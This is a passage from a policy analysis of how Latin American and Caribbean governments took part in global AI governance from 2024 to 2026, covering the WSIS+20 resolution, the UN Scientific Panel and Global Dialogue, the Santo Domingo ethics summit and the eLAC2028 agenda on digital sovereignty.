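EuroDIG (2025), a European forum on Internet governance, observed that the co-facilitators had largely rewritten the AI section in the second revision. That revision (2025) moved the fellowship from the Secretary-General to the inter-agency group but kept its purpose of letting officials take a meaningful part in global AI governance. The final text omits that purpose, which was probably the most useful part of the proposal for a small foreign ministry in Central America or the Caribbean. Officials may still receive training, but the resolution does not say that it should prepare them to negotiate.

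A global fund for AI, which the region's states had requested from the UN Advisory Body on AI in May 2024, made less progress. The G77 wanted governments to welcome the Secretary-General's report on financing as a step towards such a fund. The co-facilitators noted the report in the first revision without mentioning a fund, then removed the reference to the report in the second.

### What governments asked for

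The G77 had more success elsewhere. It asked for the list of groups whose needs deserve particular attention to include middle-income countries and countries under occupation, in conflict or hit by natural disasters. The first revision left them out, but paragraph 5 of the resolution includes them all in almost the same words as the G77's request. The mention of middle-income countries matters to Latin America because many of its countries are too rich to count as least developed but still have large gaps in skills and infrastructure. The G77 also asked for a reference to people of African descent, which appears in paragraph 24. Brazil and Colombia have promoted that term in other UN negotiations, so it may have come from the region, though the bloc's text does not identify who proposed it.

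In paragraph 89, on participation in Internet governance, governments call for measures to help people and organisations from developing countries take part, "particularly" those from African, least developed, landlocked and small island states. The list omits middle-income countries. Bolivia and Paraguay qualify as landlocked, Haiti as least developed, and the Caribbean states as small islands, but Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru fall only under the general term "developing countries". In its comments, the G77 added fellowships and other support to the paragraph, but not middle-income countries.

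The clearest Latin American contribution to the resolution came from Brazil. In April 2024, a conference in São Paulo called NETmundial+10 adopted guidelines on how governments, companies, technical experts and civil society can consult each other and reach consensus. CGI.br (2025), Brazil's Internet steering committee, devoted part of its recommendations on the review to these guidelines. The government's proposals also stressed participation by all these groups, according to CADE's *Brazil's proposals for the WSIS+20 Zero Draft emphasise equity*.

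Switzerland wanted governments to welcome the guidelines as "an important benchmark", and the EU (2025) proposed its own reference to them. The co-facilitators added a reference to them in the first revision, but in paragraph 94 of the resolution governments "take note" of them, which is much weaker than what Switzerland requested. Still, with European support, a text from a Brazilian conference is now cited in a General Assembly resolution, which neither eLAC nor the region's AI declarations achieved. The guidelines concern Internet governance rather than AI.

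Mexico supported making the Internet Governance Forum permanent. The UN created this annual meeting after the 2005 summit and opened it to governments and everyone else. Its mandate was up for renewal. CADE's *Mexico's WSIS+20 input backs permanent IGF and rights-based digital policy* reports that Mexico also wanted more participation from developing countries and regular reports to UN bodies. Governments made the forum permanent in paragraph 99 of the final text. The zero draft already contained that decision when Mexico commented on it, so Mexico's comments helped defend the proposal but did not introduce it.

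The proposal for a permanent forum needed defending because the United States and the G77 had both reserved their positions on it. Mexico, which is outside the G77, was free to support it openly. Brazil, Chile and Colombia belong to the G77, whose position can differ from what a member says in its own name.

There is less evidence for Chile and Colombia. *The Road to WSIS+20*, by Global Network Initiative and Global Partners Digital, covers both in its chapters on government positions. Camacho Gutiérrez's study of Chile for Derechos Digitales, *Visiones de Chile esenciales para el WSIS+20* (2025), came out in July, before the zero draft, so it does not cover how Chile negotiated over the text. Chile chaired eLAC throughout the review, but the resolution contains no proposal identifiable as eLAC's, although Chile's foreign minister had hoped for such influence.

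### Rights groups and the final text

Derechos Digitales also took part through GDRC-WSIS, a wider coalition of digital rights organisations. The coalition's *GDRC WSIS Submission to Zero Draft* (2025) listed passages that governments should defend throughout the negotiations, including those on cooperation with groups outside government, international human rights law and gender equality.

All three subjects remain in the resolution, in changed form. In paragraph 105, governments acknowledge the crucial part that companies, civil society and technical experts play in WSIS, but now add "within their respective roles and responsibilities", a phrase the G77 had requested for that paragraph. Rights groups tend to distrust the phrase because governments can use it to argue that only states should make public policy.

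The language on protecting people at risk became narrower during drafting. In the zero draft, governments stressed the safety of journalists, media workers, whistleblowers and human rights defenders. The first revision dropped whistleblowers and the final text dropped human rights defenders, leaving journalists, media workers and "other civil society actors".

The language on surveillance, by contrast, was stronger in the final resolution than in the co-facilitators' text of two weeks earlier. The first revision dropped the demand that states use surveillance technology only within the limits of human rights law, and the second did not restore it. The demand returned in paragraph 74 of the resolution, along with a call for surveillance companies to respect human rights. This is still much less than the moratorium that the Al Sur consortium had sought in the Compact.

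### UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI

UNESCO held its second Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Kranj, Slovenia, in February 2024 and its third in Bangkok in June 2025. At the forum, ministers, officials and experts compare how they apply the 2021 Recommendation. A Latin American minister can use it to present a national readiness assessment, find partners or ask for help. The forum does not negotiate changes to the Recommendation, which only UNESCO's member states can amend, through the General Conference.

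The forum therefore gives the region more visibility than power over global rules. UNESCO's work on AI ethics also had little influence on the WSIS review. The resolution's preamble mentions UNESCO's consultations of June 2025, but its AI section refers to neither the Recommendation nor the declarations that Latin American and Caribbean ministers had based on it.

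## New UN bodies on AI and a new regional agenda, 2026

Governments settled the rules of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue before they finished the WSIS review. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created both bodies. Costa Rica and Spain had led the talks as co-facilitators, and El Salvador and Estonia later co-chaired the first Dialogue (UN, 2026). Latin America and the Caribbean had held no comparable post in the talks on the Compact or the WSIS review. Such posts bring visibility and some say over wording, but co-facilitators have to find a text that every bloc can accept, so they have little room to promote their own region's proposals.

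### What the two bodies can do

The Panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), they publish one report a year summarizing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The report must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The Panel can therefore describe a shortage of computing power in poor countries, but its job is not to recommend who should pay to fix it. The UN Advisory Body on AI, by contrast, could propose a global fund.

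The Secretary-General draws up the list of experts from an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. At most two may come from the same country or employer. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their independence.

The Dialogue is an annual meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss non-military AI. It lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. In most years governments negotiate nothing there, but in 2027 the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The results will inform a review of the Compact.

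Kenya negotiated for the G77 throughout the eight months of talks. In the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), which Iraq delivered on the day of adoption, the bloc listed what it had sought. Its requests can be compared with the resolution:

| What the G77 sought | What the resolution provides |
|---|---|
| Strong provisions on capacity building, its first priority | One of seven topics for the Dialogue; UN agencies are encouraged to help within their existing resources |
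| A meaningful part in nominating the Panel | The Secretary-General gives "due consideration" to governments' nominees |
| A clear outcome from the Dialogue | A co-chairs' summary each year, and talks on common understandings in 2027 |
| Continuity for both bodies | The Assembly may decide on this when it reviews the Compact |

The bloc gained least on funding. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support both bodies from existing resources and left travel costs for participants from developing countries to voluntary donors. The resolution cites only earlier Assembly resolutions, not regional declarations, and gives no role to ECLAC or the other regional commissions.

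### Paraguay's vote and the region's four experts

The Assembly appointed the Panel on 12 February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

Paraguay belongs to the G77, which had taken the opposite position that day. Uruguay, which chaired the group in 2026, had just backed the Secretary-General's list in the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) and regretted the call for a vote. Mexico, speaking for itself, also regretted the call and praised the list's geographic balance. Paraguay had also signed the Santiago AI ethics declaration (2023), in which ministers favoured multilateral coordination on AI. The UN's account gives the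 American objections at length but no reason for Paraguay's vote, so saying that Paraguay shared them would be a guess.

The account only partly shows how the rest of the region voted. It names the states that opposed the list or abstained, but 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Argentina, Bolivia, Cuba and Nicaragua, which all broke with the majority in some way over the Pact for the Future in 2024, are not among the states named, so each either voted in favour or did not vote.

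Four of the 40 experts come from the region, according to the UN's *Panel Members*:

- Loreto Bravo of Chile, who directs a data science institute at the Universidad del Desarrollo
- Carlos Coello Coello of Mexico, who designs optimisation algorithms modelled on biology
- Teresa Ludermir of Brazil, who works on neural networks at the Federal University of Pernambuco
- Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis, who studies data visualisation at Washington University in St. Louis, in the United States

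The Advisory Body also had four members from the region, out of 39, but two of them held public posts. The Panel's four are all computer scientists, which suits a body that reviews research. The region has 17% of the UN's member states but 10% of the Panel's seats. Africa has eight seats, twice as many. Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines co-chair the Panel.

### The Santo Domingo summit

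The third AI ethics summit took place in Santo Domingo on 25 and 26 June 2026, ten days before the Dialogue opened. More than 20 countries approved the Santo Domingo Declaration there, again with support from UNESCO and CAF. SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) reports that the declaration promotes a roadmap for 2026–2027 with five pillars covering rules for AI, skills and jobs, people at particular risk, the environment and climate, and infrastructure.

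The planned actions include giving countries a playbook for handling disinformation incidents, an open course on AI skills, and training for officials on considering gender in public policy. A new regional group of specialists will monitor disinformation, gather evidence and develop tools for a joint response. Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in the region from Montevideo, linked this work to the region's frequent elections and heavy use of social networks, and to UNESCO's long record on press freedom and media literacy.

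The group faces a hard technical problem. Luciana Benotti, a language model researcher at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, told SciDev.Net that there is no mathematical way to separate true from false information in the output of generative models. A playbook can still help an electoral authority react quickly to a fake recording, even if nobody can build a reliable detector.

Ministers also made the working group on AI ethics a permanent body that will coordinate and monitor the roadmap, and they committed to annual summits. In 2023 they had set up a working group to prepare an intergovernmental council on AI. A permanent working group is more modest than a council, but it provides some continuity between summits. Burbano sensibly proposed judging it by how many countries turn the commitments into policy.

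Federico Lecumberry, a professor of machine learning at Uruguay's University of the Republic who did not attend, welcomed the work on disinformation but objected that the word "sovereignty" is missing from the agreement. He takes the term to imply using knowledge produced by and for the region. The omission is noticeable because dependence on foreign technology had been among the region's main complaints to the UN Advisory Body in 2024. The infrastructure pillar may address some of the same concerns in practice, but ministers missed a chance to state a shared view on sovereignty just before the world's governments met in Geneva.

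### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, opened it as co-chair. In the UN's *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the session, López argued that to take part effectively, countries need skills, infrastructure, talent, financing and institutions as well as a place in the room. This was close to the G77's position, but a co-chair speaks for the meeting, and López put forward no Salvadoran or regional proposal.

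In another *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), Uruguay called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked governments to make capacity building a permanent part of international cooperation that goes beyond isolated training courses. This meant strengthening universities, research centres and regulators, along with technology transfer and fair access to data. The Panel's preliminary report had found that computing infrastructure, data, models and expertise remain highly concentrated, which Uruguay cited as scientific confirmation of what developing countries had been saying. Uruguay also warned that the next divide would be over the capacity to shape AI as well as access to it.

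The statement contains nothing specific to Latin America and does not ask for a global fund, although the region's states had requested one in 2024 and the G77 had pressed for one during the WSIS review. Uruguay instead asked governments to put "innovative voluntary financing options" into operation, wording close to the Compact's. Guterres went further than the bloc in his own speech, saying he would soon send the Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. He added that more than 20 states had nominated centres for a UN-supported capacity-building network.

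The WSIS resolution had asked the UN agencies' working group on AI to map existing programmes, and at the Dialogue the agencies presented an enlarged online directory. They counted 623 capacity-building initiatives, only 87 of which involved more than one UN body, according to the UN's transcript of the second day, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Tools and research products dominated the list, with comparatively little training. The directory may help small ministries find support faster, but it does not provide computing power.

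In the same session, one panellist recommended using the guidelines from NETmundial+10, the 2024 Internet governance conference in São Paulo, to set up AI governance processes. The recommendation was not binding, but it was a small success for Brazil because it brought the guidelines into the discussion of AI.

Civil society in the region prepared separately. Globethics' *Bringing Latin America's Voice to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that more than 20 organisations and universities met online on 19 June to agree on priorities. Adriana Baravalle of Argentina's Universidad Austral said at the meeting that countries without sovereignty over their data and infrastructure "remain in a subordinate position in the global digital economy". A week later, ministers left the word "sovereignty" out of the Santo Domingo Declaration.

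In their summary, the co-chairs listed four areas of emerging convergence. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, one is that persistent divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. This matches what the region had told the UN in 2024, but African and Asian governments had made the same argument, and the Panel had just supplied evidence for it.

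### eLAC2028 and digital sovereignty

On 2 December 2026, the tenth Ministerial Conference adopted eLAC2028 in São Paulo. La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026) reports that 24 countries approved it and that Brazil took over the chair from Chile. The new agenda has 36 objectives, two fewer than eLAC2026, and is the first to include AI in its title, the Digital and Artificial Intelligence Agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean. Digital sovereignty is also more prominent. eLAC2026 mentioned it as a reason for more computing capacity, while TeleSemana's *América Latina adopta la agenda eLAC2028 con la soberanía digital como prioridad* (2026) now describes it as a regional priority.

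Whether governments went further on global forums is less certain. Objective 13 of eLAC2026 had committed them only to taking part in global, regional and national AI initiatives. 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026) describes the new objectives as covering the capacities and conditions for AI infrastructure, and the economic and social changes that AI brings. It attributes the call for a common voice abroad to an ECLAC official, Marco Llinás, and does not present it as a decision of the conference.

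ECLAC presented five studies in São Paulo. One reviewed progress on eLAC2026 and set out the basis for eLAC2028. Others covered AI in the region's companies, high-performance computing, and how countries can capture more of the value that AI creates. As with the "development traps" of 2024, ministers received the secretariat's analysis before they settled their text, but the studies' titles alone do not show how much of it the ministers adopted.

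Llinás, who directs ECLAC's division for productive development, explained digital sovereignty in practical terms, saying that countries should know what they are getting when they buy technology and should buy from several suppliers. The region's cheap, clean energy attracts data centres, but Llinás said the region should do more than provide land for them and should keep some freedom to decide how to manage the data. He added that it does not need to take part in every stage of the AI industry and could specialise, for example in applications for agriculture.

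Others use "sovereignty" differently. At the Dialogue, a speaker from the Inter-American Development Bank said that technological sovereignty meant coordination between countries, not doing everything alone. Baravalle's version is more demanding, since a country that buys from five foreign cloud companies still does not control the infrastructure. The G77 uses the word in the older diplomatic sense, to protect each state's freedom to set its own policy. The United States also invoked sovereignty when it objected to the Panel in February. A regional declaration in favour of digital sovereignty could therefore win wide support without settling whether a country should build a public data centre, sign a contract with a second supplier or resist a UN rule.

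### Heavy use, little investment

The latest figures from the Latin American AI index, produced by ECLAC and Chile's national centre for AI (CENIA), help explain why the subject keeps returning. ABC Color's *Avance de la IA impulsa debate sobre soberanía digital durante la Asamblea* (2026) reports that, according to the 2025 edition, Latin America and the Caribbean account for 14% of visits to AI tools worldwide but attract only 1.12% of global investment in AI.

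The region has about 8% of the world's population but a larger share of visits to AI tools, while its share of investment is only about a seventh of its share of population. Visits are a rough measure of use, since a student's quick question counts the same as an engineer's working day. But the gap between use and investment is so large that a better measure of use probably wouldn't close it.

In a regional position document for the Dialogue, Globethics (2026) says that people in the region more often have basic AI literacy than specialised frontier skills, and that computing infrastructure, connectivity and good open data are all in short supply. This suggests that short courses, the easiest kind of capacity building for donors to fund, would address the region's smaller problem. Money for computing and advanced research would do more, but governments have found it the hardest support to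 get from the UN.

### One voice or several

Llinás said in São Paulo that Latin America should speak "with one voice" in international forums on AI, despite its ideological differences. ECLAC had similarly said in March that it was critical for the region to develop common positions and amplify its voice in global debates.

Few small foreign ministries can follow the Panel, the Dialogue, the WSIS meetings and UNESCO at once, and a shared regional position would let them divide the work. Such a position could also protect interests that larger blocs overlook. The G77, for example, did not try to add middle-income countries to the WSIS paragraph on participation in Internet governance.

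The G77 has an established place in UN negotiations, which eLAC lacks. Its foreign ministers, meeting in New York on 25 September 2026 with Uruguay in the chair, adopted a *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) that described the group as a way to "enhance our joint negotiating capacity within the United Nations system". They also said that inequitable structures persist in the world's technological systems, as in trade and finance, and reaffirmed the UN's central role in dealing with global challenges. A Latin American government that wants money for computing has far better prospects with more than 130 states behind it than with 32. However, the bloc's statements have to suit all its members, as Uruguay's did in Geneva, and Mexico does not belong to it.

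Brazil also has other international channels. It belongs to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies whose foreign ministers called in September 2025 for AI governance under the UN that respects national sovereignty, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025). In 2026 France brought Brazil, India, Kenya, South Korea and Egypt into AI discussions among advanced economies, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Brazil was the only Latin American country in that group. It is now the government best placed to present a regional position abroad, but with these other channels it probably needs one less than any other government in the region.

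The region's own institutions are also split. eLAC has a working group on AI, one of four that ECLAC (2026) lists, while the AI ethics summits have their own permanent working group with UNESCO and CAF. Governments' capacities also differ. Globethics cites an index of AI and democratic values on which Uruguay scores 10, Brazil, Chile and Peru 8 each, and Venezuela 3. Countries with and without a working regulator may both ask for capacity building but need quite different things.

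The votes are only limited evidence against a common voice, because in February 2026 only Paraguay opposed the Panel and no other government in the region abstained. That vote also concerned only a list of names. But Paraguay's vote shows that neither a regional declaration nor G77 membership binds how a government votes. If "one voice" means all 33 countries, a single government can prevent it. A joint proposal from the 24 countries that approved eLAC2028 would be easier to agree on, and any delegation could introduce it in New York.

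The region's governments can work towards the talks on common understandings at the second Dialogue, which meets in New York in May 2027, while Brazil chairs eLAC. eLAC's presiding officers may present the regional agenda there, but national delegations would still have to negotiate.
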